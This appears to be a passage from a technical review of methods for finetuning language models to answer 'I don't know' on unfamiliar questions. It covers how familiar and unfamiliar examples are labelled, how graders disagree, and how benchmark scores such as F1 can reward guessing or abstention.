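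Most studies of label smoothing in finetuning measure calibration, or how well a model's probabilities match its accuracy. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, finetuned several families of open models on instruction data and tested them on MMLU. Ordinary SFT made the models overconfident. Smoothing reduced the calibration error with almost no change in accuracy, but among the Llama 3 models it helped the 8-billion-parameter version most, the 3-billion one much less, and the 1-billion one least. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found the same overconfidence after finetuning in every language it tested, and proposed smoothing as a remedy. Gains in task performance are less certain. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried five smoothing rates on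 a tool-use task with a small Qwen model. The best rate beat ordinary SFT by about three points, but some did worse.

Better calibration does not always make errors easier to find. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers with and without label smoothing and let them reject the images they were least confident about. To keep errors among the accepted images to 1%, the smoothed models had to reject nearly all images. Xia and colleagues traced this to the training updates, which lower the model's top score more when its prediction is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong, and so narrow the gap in scores between correct predictions and errors.

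Spreading the labels of only the unfamiliar examples should have the opposite effect, because it lowers confidence where the model lacks the knowledge and leaves the known examples alone. Few studies from 2025 or 2026 come close to testing this. The closest is *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026), which finetuned three open models on chat data with individual facts marked and scored for risk, meaning how weakly each was supported. It adds a penalty when the model gives a high probability to a token in a risky fact. The penalty moves probability to other tokens in proportion to what the model already gives them, so the alternatives are at least plausible. However, it applies only if the original token would still be the model's first choice after the planned reduction. By the paper's formula, a token in a fact with the highest possible risk score would drop to a probability of zero, so the penalty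 never applies to it.

The average score on three factual tests rose by 0.5 points for Qwen3-4B, 2.8 for Qwen3-8B and 1.4 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with ordinary SFT. This is weak evidence about defaults, because all three tests gave the model documents to answer from. The risk scores also measured whether a claim had support, not whether the base model knew it.

*Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (Nguyen, He and colleagues, 2025) takes soft targets from a larger model. The share of summaries consistent with the article rose by one to two points for a finetuned Llama 2 model, but summarising also depends on a supplied text. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* uses a model's own earlier predictions as soft targets, mainly to protect facts it already knew. The MMLU runs on Llama 2 therefore remain the most direct test of spread labels on unfamiliar questions.

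### Fixed answers in hard cases

Users can mistake a fixed answer for knowledge. If a model learns to answer "1970" whenever it cannot recall a date, a user who asks twice will get the same year both times and reasonably take this as a sign that the model knows the date. The default answers B and C did little harm in a 2024 test because the researchers knew they were defaults, but users of a commercial assistant would not know this.

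The bias can also affect questions the model partly knows. Suppose it gives A a probability of 60% and B 40%, and these figures are accurate. If training on fixed answers doubles the odds of B, the probabilities become 43% and 57%, so the model switches to B and is right on 40% of such questions instead of 60%. The Llama 2 models still favoured the correct letter on familiar questions, but some evidence suggests that trained answers spread further than intended. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites an earlier finding that, after a model learns new facts, the words in those answers become more likely even in irrelevant contexts. A fixed answer repeated over thousands of examples would presumably have a stronger effect.

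A model can learn to ignore the question when nearly all its training targets are the same. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes finetuning a small Gemma model to state how sure it was of an answer. After a filter had removed the low-confidence examples, most of the remaining 1,107 had a target of 95%, and the model learned to say 95% regardless of the question. Without the filter, 729 examples had a target of 5% and 963 a target of 95%, and the model's stated confidence did distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Training with a fixed target for unfamiliar examples thus also requires enough familiar examples with varied targets, or the model can learn to give the fixed target for every question.

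Fixed answers make the most sense where the system cannot abstain. Suppose a triage system must mark every patient as urgent or routine, and 10% of the patients it cannot assess are urgent. Delaying an urgent patient does 20 units of harm, and seeing a routine one early does 1. Always answering "routine" for these patients is right 90% of the time and does an average of 2 units of harm per patient. Splitting the answers evenly does 1.45. Always answering "urgent" does the least harm, 0.9, even though it is right only 10% of the time.

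In 2023 work on image networks, Kang and colleagues recommended choosing the training loss so that the constant output with the lowest loss is a cautious action. Their tests always included the option to abstain, and they left multi-step tasks to future work. The reward predictor came fairly close to an ideal policy that they had calibrated on the unfamiliar images. Even a well-chosen cautious action has the detection problem, because a nurse who sees "urgent" cannot tell whether it is a diagnosis or a default unless the system has a separate label for patients it could not assess.

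### A token for missing knowledge

A special token avoids this confusion because it never appears in an ordinary answer. Software can also detect it and show a message, run a search or call a person. In *I Don't Know*, Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024) added a token called IDK to several existing models. They then continued pretraining on about a billion tokens of general text, without labels for what the models knew.

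Whenever the model's likeliest next token is wrong, the method moves part of the target probability from the right token to IDK. The share it moves is

λ = Π × (1 − p(right token) / p(likeliest token)),

where Π is a cap, set to one half. Take the sentence "Paris is the capital of". If the model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.6 and "France" 0.3, λ is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, so the target is 75% "France" and 25% IDK. If "France" had only 0.06, the IDK share would be 45%. When the model's first choice is right, λ is zero, and an extra penalty discourages any probability on IDK.

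The cap keeps IDK's share of the target from exceeding the right answer's. IDK can still become the model's first choice because of frequency, which also explains the blind guess. Across many sentences about birthplaces the model cannot recall, each city is the right token in only a few, while IDK has a share of the target in most. Without the cap and the penalty, training collapsed and the model put most of its probability on IDK everywhere.

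A weakness of the formula is that λ measures how strongly the model prefers a wrong token, not how unsure the model is. If a model gave ten cities a probability of one tenth each, λ would be zero whichever city was right, although the model would clearly be guessing.

The effect of IDK training on Mistral 7B depended on the questions. Out of every 100 TriviaQA questions, the original model got 52 right and 48 wrong. After the training, it still got 52 right, but it got about 20 wrong and declined about 28. On PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects, right answers fell from about 36 to 21 per 100 and wrong ones from 64 to 6. Further training on the same text with the ordinary loss changed almost nothing, so new knowledge can't explain these results.

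Semantic entropy on the untrained model did nearly as well, with 24 wrong answers on TriviaQA and 9 on PopQA for the same number of right answers. It needs several samples per question, while the IDK token needs only one. The two smallest models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, did not learn the token at all, and their general language ability got worse. In summarisation tests, Cohen and colleagues ignored the token because it was likely to appear somewhere in a long text.

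*Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to SFT with a method called SEAL, which uses the same formula and a similar token. On PopQA, the token's probability was below 0.1 for 75% of the questions the model knew, and the token was among the top three predictions for 78% of the questions it did not know. By default, SEAL avoids continuations where the token's probability is high and never outputs the token itself. For Llama 3 8B, this raised PopQA accuracy to 39%, compared with 32% after ordinary SFT and 33% for the base model. On TriviaQA, it recovered most of the accuracy lost in SFT, reaching 66.5%, compared with 64.1% after SFT and 67.0% for the base model.

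### Leaving the examples out

If a developer removes every unfamiliar example, the formula for the blind guess no longer applies, because it sums over those examples. The model's default then depends on the base model's tendencies and on the familiar examples, which all demonstrate confident answers. In the test of 100 questions, this model would probably also score about 70, but nobody could know in advance which answer letters to distrust.

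Removing unfamiliar examples does reduce the damage they cause. In the SEAL experiments, finetuning Llama 3 8B only on examples it knew raised accuracy from 64.1% to 65.4% on TriviaQA and from 32.3% to 35.8% on PopQA, compared with finetuning on all examples. Removal did not help consistently with long answers, which can contain both known and unknown facts, so Becker and colleagues remove single claims instead. In *What Models Know, How Well They Know It*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) sample the base model several times on each example to estimate how well it knows the answer, then scale the training signal to match, so an example can count for less without being removed.

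## Deciding which examples are unfamiliar

Every option for the targets, including leaving examples out, requires the developer to first sort the finetuning data into familiar and unfamiliar examples. Researchers can't look up a model's knowledge in its parameters, so they test the base model on the questions, with a few solved examples in the prompt. The procedures differ in how many answers they collect, how they grade them and how many must be correct for an example to count as familiar. These choices change the label of a large share of the data.

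### Counting wrong answers

The simplest procedure is the rule Kang and colleagues used for TriviaQA, which counts a question as unfamiliar if more than six of the model's 12 answers are wrong. This works when an answer is plainly right or wrong. Biographies and film plots mix true and false statements, so for these they sampled two responses, averaged the number of false facts, and used this score to sort test prompts. *The Hobbit: An Unexpected Journey* scored 0 and *Sam and Friends*, a puppet show, scored 6. The score depends on length as well as knowledge, since a response with three false facts scores 3 whether it also has twenty true ones or none.

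A cut-off on 12 samples is also noisy. If the base model is right exactly half the time, there is a 39% chance that more than six of the 12 answers will be wrong, so running the procedure again could easily give the same question a different target.

### The four SliCK categories

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona et al., 2024) sorts questions into four categories with a method called SliCK. SliCK estimates P_Correct(q, a; M, T), the probability that model M gives the correct answer *a* to question *q* at temperature T, which sets how random the choice of each token is. At T = 0 the model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

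They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. For each question they wrote ten prompts, each with four solved examples of the same type of question. They collected one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers (at T = 0.5) per prompt, or 170 answers per question. The table shows the resulting categories and the share of the 81,700 training questions in each.

| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example | Share |
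|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | always right | any | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | sometimes right | any | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 25% |
| WeaklyKnown | never right | right at least once | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | never right | never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 34% |

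The Unknown label held up well in a later check, in which the model answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly after finetuning on other facts. Gekhman and colleagues also tried a test that needs less compute, which shows the model the correct answer and asks whether it is true. When the two methods marked the same share of questions as unknown, the finetuned model correctly answered more of the questions marked by this second test, so the test had labeled as unknown more facts that the model could produce.

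However, the threshold for counting a question as known is very lenient, since one correct answer in 170 is enough. The sampled answers about Scott McGrew included "musician" and "journalist". A model that knew nothing about him and guessed among fifty common occupations would very probably name the right one at least once.

The categories also vary with the type of question. Only 5% of the questions about which country a place is in were Unknown, compared with 53% of those about where a person was born. A model trained to abstain on the Unknown examples could therefore learn to abstain on birthplace questions in general, the same kind of shortcut that TriviaQA may have allowed.

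### One model, three graders

For knowledge-weighted tuning, Lee and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B each question five times, with three new solved examples each time. The knowledge score is the share of the five answers that are right. They add a special token for missing knowledge after the original answer only when the score is zero.

They graded the same kind of answers in three ways: by exact match with the reference answer, by word overlap with it (ROUGE), and by asking a larger model, Gemma 3 12B, whether the answer was correct. The table gives the share of questions that scored zero on a general question set (HaluEval), a medical one (MedQA) and a school science one (SciQ).

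| Grader | HaluEval | MedQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 66.75% | 87.98% | 40.00% |
| Word overlap | 49.83% | 80.28% | 25.84% |
| Model judge | 47.74% | 67.34% | 14.38% |

With the same base model, switching from exact match to the model judge changes the label of about a fifth of the HaluEval questions. On SciQ, nearly two thirds of the questions that exact match labels unknown are at least partly known under the judge.

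The judge is probably more accurate than word overlap or exact match. Lee and colleagues had one person grade 500 responses, and on HaluEval the judge agreed with that person 93% of the time, compared with 82% for word overlap and 63% for exact match. One annotator is weak evidence, and the comparison favours word overlap, because they chose its threshold to maximise agreement with the same person.

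Exact match did much better in the SliCK study. Of 100 answers that it had marked wrong, 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases and four were more or less specific than the reference. Those questions mostly ask for a short name, and the solved examples show the format. SliCK also counts a question as known if just one of 170 answers matches exactly, so a strict grader causes fewer errors than it would with five answers.

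### Testing single claims

In their method, Recall Rewrite, Becker and colleagues test every claim the way they tested the "Dear Prudence" example, with five questions and two answers to each. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, picks out the claims that require knowledge, writes the questions and judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The claim counts as known if

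- at least two of the five questions received a supporting answer, and
- at most two of the five received a contradicting answer.

A question with one answer of each kind counts towards both conditions. Support from a single question is not enough because a question worded much like the claim can reveal the answer. The rule allows some contradictions because a vague question may have several correct answers.

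With these settings, Becker and colleagues classified about 21% of claims as unfamiliar to Qwen3-4B-Base. The share rose to 46% when they required three questions on which both answers supported the claim, and fell to 15% when they ignored contradictions.

Some errors come from the questions. One response in their data stated that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Another claim already covered the city, so this one added only the year, but all five questions asked for both. Nine of the ten answers gave 1596, but three named the wrong city, each in reply to a different question, so the claim failed. A nearly identical claim about the capital moving from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596 passed because its questions happened to mention Kraków.

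The judge can also be too strict. One claim described what a *large* language model is trained to do. Eight of the ten answers referred to "language models" or similar, but GPT-5 mini marked these as unrelated, and the claim counted as unknown. Of the 8,199 claims that Recall Rewrite removed, 1,575 (19%) had no contradicting answer, though the base model may have lacked some of those facts.

The pipeline cost about $44 in GPT-5 mini fees for 3,468 examples. At that rate, testing the 2.15 million SFT examples of the smaller Olmo 3 model would cost around $27,000, plus the computing time for the base model's answers. That is a lot for a university group but little for a large developer. SliCK required more than 15 million answers for its whole dataset. Cheaper tests may be possible, such as the one in *Does This Look Familiar to You?* (Park, 2025), which uses a model's internal states and doesn't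 require grading any answers.

### The same question under four procedures

The table shows how far the procedures can disagree. It gives the calculated chance that each one will label a question unfamiliar, assuming that the base model answers the question correctly with a fixed probability, each answer is independent of the others, and every wrong answer contradicts the claim.

| Procedure | Answers per question or claim | Right 2% of the time | Right 20% of the time | Right 60% of the time |
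|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, TriviaQA | 12 | over 99% | 98% | 16% |
| SliCK | 170 | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Knowledge-weighted tuning | 5 | 90% | 33% | 1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 10 | over 99% | over 99% | 75% |

The actual figures will differ, because a model's answers to the same question tend to resemble each other and a wrong answer may be unrelated to the claim rather than contradicting it. But if the model gets a question right one time in five, two of these procedures would almost certainly classify it as unfamiliar, another would certainly classify it as known, and the fourth's result would depend on chance. Recall Rewrite would usually reject even a claim that the model gets right more often than not, because one wrong answer is enough for a question to count as contradicting the claim.

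Two studies that report "unknown" examples may thus have trained on quite different material. For example, if a developer combines SliCK's labels with a result about abstention from Kang and colleagues, the resulting method may behave differently from the methods in either study.

### Recall and knowledge

All four procedures test whether the model produces a fact. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that failing to generate a fact differs from not knowing it, but they treat the two as the same for training, as earlier work had done.

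Even extensive sampling can miss answers that a model has some knowledge of. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It then added the correct answer if it had not come up, and trained a simple classifier on the models' internal states to rank all the candidates. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first although the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Every procedure described here would label such a question unfamiliar. The ranking does not prove that the model could be made to state the fact, since recognising a name in a list is easier than recalling it.

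Calderon and colleagues found the same gap in much larger models, and concluded that recall is now the main bottleneck for factual accuracy. They sort facts into five profiles:

- *Encoding failure*: the model neither encodes the fact nor knows it.
- *Recall failure*: the model encodes the fact but does not know it, even with reasoning.
- *Direct recall*: the model encodes the fact and knows it without reasoning.
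- *Recall with thinking*: the model encodes the fact but knows it only with reasoning.
- *Inference without encoding*: the model does not seem to encode the fact but gets it right with reasoning, perhaps by deduction or a good guess.

The gap between encoding a fact and recalling it is clearest for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall 85% of the popular facts it encoded but only 63% of the obscure ones. Questions that reverse the order in which the source text mentions two things were also harder. GPT-5 recalled 83% of encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than the others, which suggests that the models store the link but have trouble using it in reverse.

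Among Google's open Gemma 3 models, the share of facts with an encoding failure fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. The finetuning experiments on abstention mostly used small models, in which an unfamiliar fact is often absent. In a frontier model, an unfamiliar fact from Wikipedia is more likely to be stored but hard to recall. Whether finetuning has the same effect in both cases is an open question.

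### Abstaining on a recoverable fact

Reasoning can help models recall some of these facts. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, mostly on questions that need a single fact and no deduction. It measured the chance that at least one of *k* answers is right, for *k* up to 100. Reasoning raised this chance for every model and both question sets, and nearly doubled it in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on a set of hard short questions. The gap often widened as *k* grew, which suggests that reasoning does more than make likely answers likelier. If that were its only effect, the gap should have narrowed with more samples.

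They then tested why reasoning helped, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they replaced its reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, accuracy on the hard questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. Some of the benefit therefore comes from extra computation, regardless of the text's content. The rest seems to come from recalling related facts. When they extracted the facts that the model had listed while reasoning, deleted any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning off, it regained most of the benefit. Recalling facts this way is risky, because reasoning that contained invented facts led to a wrong final answer more often.

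On the Wikipedia facts, the best models failed to recall roughly 30% directly and 11–12% even with reasoning. A developer who tested such a model without reasoning would assign the target "I don't know" to about 30 facts in 100, although the model could answer about 18 of them if it reasoned first.

Whether those 18 targets are mistakes depends on how people will use the finished model. If it must answer without reasoning first, it will mostly get these questions wrong, so abstention is the better response even though its parameters contain the facts. If it reasons before answering, the same targets train it to abstain on questions it could have answered. The developer should then test the model with reasoning on, and a better target for a recoverable fact may be the reasoning that leads to it. However, base models haven't been trained to reason, so testing the base model can miss facts that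 the finished assistant would recover.

Always reasoning before answering would avoid the problem but require more computation. Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models could access 10–20% of facts only through reasoning, so most of the extra computation would go to questions that did not need it. To decide when to reason, a model must detect that direct recall is failing, and it must do much the same to decide when to abstain.

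### The cost of wrong labels

Suppose a procedure finds 70% of the truly unfamiliar examples and gives them the target "I don't know". It misses the other 30%, perhaps because the model guessed them correctly, and they keep their original answers, which are all different. If the model can't distinguish the two groups, its best fixed prediction is 70% "I don't know" and 30% spread over many answers. Abstention is then the most likely output, but a model that samples from this distribution will still invent an answer about 30% of the time. Such a model could abstain perfectly on a benchmark that uses greedy decoding and still often make things up for its users.

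A lower temperature hides part of the error. At T = 0.5, sampling squares each token's probability and rescales the results to sum to one. If the 30% is split evenly over 30 different opening words, the chance of an invented answer falls to about 0.6%. If all those answers open with the same words, such as "The answer is", it falls only to about 16%. A shared opening can also make greedy decoding fail. If 45% of the unfamiliar examples were relabelled and the other 55% started with "The answer is", greedy decoding would choose that opening and invent an answer every time.

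Errors in the other direction cause over-abstention. If the reference answer is "NYC" and the base model always writes "New York City", exact match scores it zero, and a fact the model knows gets the target "I don't know". Errors like this seem worse than sampling noise because a bad grader can mislabel a question anywhere on the scale. Noise mostly changes the labels of questions close to the cut-off, where answering and abstaining are about equally good if the cut-off is well chosen.

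What counts as well chosen follows from the reward threshold b/(1 + b), where a wrong answer costs *b* and a correct one earns 1. Any cut-off on the share of correct answers therefore implies a value for *b*:

- The TriviaQA rule of Kang and colleagues draws the line at about one half, which makes a wrong answer as bad as a correct one is good.
- Their MMLU rule draws it at about 70%, which makes a wrong answer 2.3 times as bad.
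- SliCK draws it at one correct answer in 170, which makes a wrong answer cost almost nothing.

SliCK's threshold is suited to finding facts that never appear in the model's answers. If it were used to decide when the model should abstain, many questions that the model nearly always gets wrong would keep their original answers as training targets. A developer who considers a wrong answer three times as bad as a correct one is good should set the threshold at 75%, labeling a question unfamiliar unless at least 9 of the 12 answers are right.

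## What a test of the method has to measure

After finetuning a model with "I don't know" as the target for unfamiliar examples, a developer has to test whether the method worked. The usual test asks new questions with known answers and counts how many responses are correct, wrong or abstentions. These counts do not show whether the model abstained on the questions it would have answered wrongly. To check this, the developer can repeat the questions on which the model abstained and instruct it to always answer.

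The table compares four models with the same knowledge. One answers all 100 questions and gets 50 right, and the other three abstain on some questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Right when it answers | Over-abstention | Justified abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 0% | – |
| Abstains selectively | 40 | 10 | 50 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Abstains at random | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
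| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 100 | – | 100% | 50% |

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The selective model has an accuracy of 40% and a coverage of 50%, because coverage also counts wrong answers. Its over-abstention rate is 20%, because it abstained on 10 of the 50 questions it could have answered correctly. An abstention is justified if the model's answer would have been wrong, and 40 of its 50 abstentions were justified.

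The share of justified abstentions means little unless compared with the model's error rate. All these models are wrong on half the questions when they have to answer, so even random abstentions would be justified half the time. Lucky guesses also distort the results. On questions with four options, a model with no knowledge would guess a quarter of the answers correctly, so a quarter of its abstentions would look like over-abstention even though it knew none of the answers.

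Like the familiarity labels, the counts depend on the grader. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a failed exact match need not be a hallucination. Abstentions are also hard to count. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* compared a language model as grader with a fixed rule that matched answers against a list and looked for abstentions in the first sentence. On a random sample of replies, the language model agreed with carefully checked labels 97% of the time, and the rule 84%. For one of the tested models, the language model grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, and the rule counted only 1%.

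### Scores that favour guessing

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions about mostly obscure facts, is a common test of factual recall. Developers often report its F1 score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of answers that are right. If *c* is the share of questions answered correctly and *r* the share of abstentions,

F1 = 2c / (2 − r).

*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024), which describes a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, gives an example of how this score can mislead. A model that always guesses gets 6% of the questions right and 94% wrong, for an F1 of 6%. After training to abstain, it gets 3% right and 3% wrong and abstains on 94%. Its F1 falls to 0.06/1.06, or about 5.7%, although it now gives 3 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 94. If it had also abstained on the 3 it got wrong, its F1 would be 5.8%, still lower than when it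 always guessed.

A model that knows little can raise its F1 with guesses that are very unlikely to be right. F1 is 2C/(N + C + W), for C correct and W wrong answers to N questions. Answering one more question, with a probability *p* of being right, adds 2*p* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. The score therefore rises on average whenever *p* is more than half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 6% gains by guessing wherever it has more than a 3% chance of being right.

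Phi-4 followed this pattern. Its training taught it to abstain on questions it usually got wrong, and it abstained on more and more of SimpleQA as training went on. Its final F1 was 3.0%, lower than its base model's score and lower than the 5.4% of Qwen 2.5 14B, a model of the same size that the base model had beaten. Abdin and colleagues consider the final behavior better for users, and the example supports that view.

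### Scores that favour abstention

The opposite mistake is to count an abstention as a success. Suppose a factuality score for biographies is the share of claims that are true, and a response with no claims counts as fully correct. A model that scores 60% when it writes a biography of everyone would score 80% if it abstained on a random half of the people, and 100% if it abstained on all of them. The hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' benchmark has a similar weakness, because a model that always abstains would have a rate of zero.

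*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives an even simpler case. A program with a small database and a calculator could answer a fixed list of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be nearly useless. A low error rate is therefore evidence for the method only if the report also gives coverage or over-abstention.

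### A penalty tied to a stated threshold

The same paper, by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that the reward for guessing is a main reason why hallucinations survive finetuning. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unsure the model is. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine used this kind of grading, and the tenth gave abstentions partial credit at most. Developers use such scores to help choose training data, methods and finished models, so a few separate tests for hallucination cannot outweigh them.

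The paper proposes to change the scoring of the main benchmarks and to state the rule in each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer would earn 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer would cost

t / (1 − t).

Solving the reward threshold *t* = *b*/(1 + *b*) for the penalty *b* gives *b* = *t*/(1 − *t*). A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, 0.75 gives 3 (the paper prints 2, which does not fit its formula), and 0.9 gives 9. With a penalty of 3, the four models in the table score −100, +10, −50 and 0 in total, so the selective model scores highest. With a penalty of 9, it scores −50, and the model that always abstains is better. A single score without a stated threshold doesn't show which of these two models is better, because their ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer.

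*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested the proposal on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It compared each model with a more cautious version that generated two answers and abstained if they disagreed. Caution lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, but raised its score from 0.18 to 0.30 when wrong answers carried a stated penalty of 1. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the added caution, so they would have done better by abstaining every time.

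### Objections to the proposal

The experiment shows that scoring by accuracy puts a cautious model at a disadvantage, but not that this disadvantage is why models still hallucinate. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to reward models as another possible cause, because they learn from human raters who often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. New benchmark rules would not change that preference.

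Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so tests that state one are less like ordinary use. They also concede that using only three outcomes is a simplification. The scheme treats a wrong date in a quiz and a wrong capacity limit for an elevator as equally bad, and it has no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess...".

A more damaging objection is that models may not apply the threshold. In the 2026 experiments, frontier models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* found no such increase in 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When its author added a line telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", average abstention at a threshold of 0.75 rose from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage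 point with that line and lowered it by 5.5 points without it. A high abstention rate in such a test can therefore be a reaction to the wording of the prompt.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that fixed training rewards also build in a single attitude to risk. The same is true of fixed finetuning targets. The paper describes a method for training models to adapt to thresholds stated in the prompt, which an earlier attempt had failed to do. But a model's ability to adapt on request doesn't show how it behaves by default. To measure that, the test has to include prompts that don't mention thresholds or abstention.

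### Whether abstentions track errors

A prompt that urges caution can make a model abstain more often without making it better at choosing when to abstain. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) proposed the Refusal Index in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* to measure only how well a model makes that choice. The index is the rank correlation between the model's probability of abstaining on a question and its probability of getting it wrong. It is 1 if the model is always more likely to abstain on the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if the two probabilities are unrelated.

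One response per question does not reveal these probabilities, so Pan and colleagues estimate the correlation from two passes. In the first, the model may abstain. In the second, they repeat only the questions it abstained on and require an answer. This sorts the questions into four groups, by whether the model first abstained and whether its eventual answer was wrong. They assume that the tendencies to abstain and to err follow a joint normal distribution, and find the correlation that best fits the four counts. For the selective model in the table, the counts are 40, 10, 10 and 40, which gives an index of about 0.8. The model that abstains at random scores 0.

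They tested the index with four prompts that asked for different degrees of caution. Across five models on SimpleQA, F1 varied by 22% of its average from prompt to prompt, and the index varied by 9%. For the smallest model, Gemma 3 12B, the index varied by 23%. Accuracy explained only about a quarter of the differences in the index among 16 models, so a model that knows more is not necessarily much better at recognising what it doesn't know.

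For a finetuned model, the index can distinguish better judgement from a general increase in caution. But it doesn't measure how often the model abstains, so a model that abstains on one question in a hundred could score well and still guess at nearly everything it doesn't know. The index also ranked models less consistently than F1 across eight test settings. Agreement between rankings was 0.47 for the index and 0.90 for F1, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Pan and colleagues attribute F1's consistency to its dependence on accuracy and abstention rates. When they removed those influences statistically, agreement was 0.49 for the index and 0.39 for F1.

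The second pass, in which the model is told to answer, is less reliable for models trained to abstain. Pan and colleagues count any abstention in that pass as a wrong answer. This matters little for models that follow the instruction, but a model finetuned heavily on "I don't know" may keep saying it, and all those abstentions would then count as justified. A safer comparison uses a second copy of the model, finetuned on the same questions with the original answers as targets. Its answers show roughly what the abstaining model could have said.

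### Controls for a convincing experiment

Even good results on all these measures would not show what caused them. A convincing experiment needs six controls, each ruling out a different alternative explanation.

1. Change only the targets, and keep the questions, their order and the training settings the same. Otherwise the effect may come from the amount or mix of data. Several runs with different random seeds are necessary to exclude chance. This control has a gap, because replacing a true answer with "I don't know" also removes a new fact from the training data, and new facts may cause errors by themselves. Switching between two sets of guesses, such as an even spread and a fixed pair of letters, largely avoids the problem.

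2. Match the number of abstention labels. Random placement of the "I don't know" targets, as in the TriviaQA runs, excludes a general reluctance to answer. A stricter control uses labels made for a different model, since questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* applied it to a version of OLMo 3 7B trained on 2,276 trivia questions to decide when to answer. The model chose no better than a copy trained on another model's labels, so it had probably learned which questions are generally difficult. In a single run with Qwen2.5 7B, the model's own labels did help slightly.

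3. Test at several degrees of familiarity, which the experimenter measures on the base model before finetuning. An average over all questions can't distinguish a model that abstains a little more everywhere from one that abstains where its knowledge runs out. Partly familiar questions matter most here, because the blind guess makes no clear prediction for them.

4. Test outside the training topics and prompts, to exclude the possibility that the model has tied abstention to a subject or a phrase. The trained OLMo model answered only 1% of questions at a stated threshold of 0.75. When the prompt also included "Keep your reply to a few words.", it answered at least 93%. That model had learned to abstain only when the prompt stated a threshold, so its abstention may have been unusually fragile, but a test with a single prompt format would have missed the problem entirely.

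5. Retest after further training. An effect measured straight after SFT may be a temporary habit that the next stage removes. In all four open model families in the same study, preference tuning made the models more overconfident on multiple-choice questions, by nine percentage points on average, while their accuracy barely changed.

6. Repeat the experiment on larger and newer models, with reasoning switched on and off. An effect that depends on a complete absence of knowledge could shrink or disappear in frontier models, which often store the facts they fail to recall.

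## Training the answer "I don't know", and abstention on known questions

Once a developer has sorted the examples, the simplest use of the labels is to teach abstention on short factual questions. Supervised recipes since 2023 generally keep the true answer as the target when the model already answers correctly, and add or substitute an admission of ignorance when it does not. Models trained this way abstain more, but they also abstain on many questions they used to answer correctly. Much of the work since 2024 tries to preserve more of those correct answers.

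### A guess with a warning

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked the base model each training question once and compared its answer with the reference. Every training target contained the true answer, followed by the question "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" and then "I am sure" if the base model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. The trained model therefore answers every question, and by default it responds to an unfamiliar one by guessing and then saying it is unsure.

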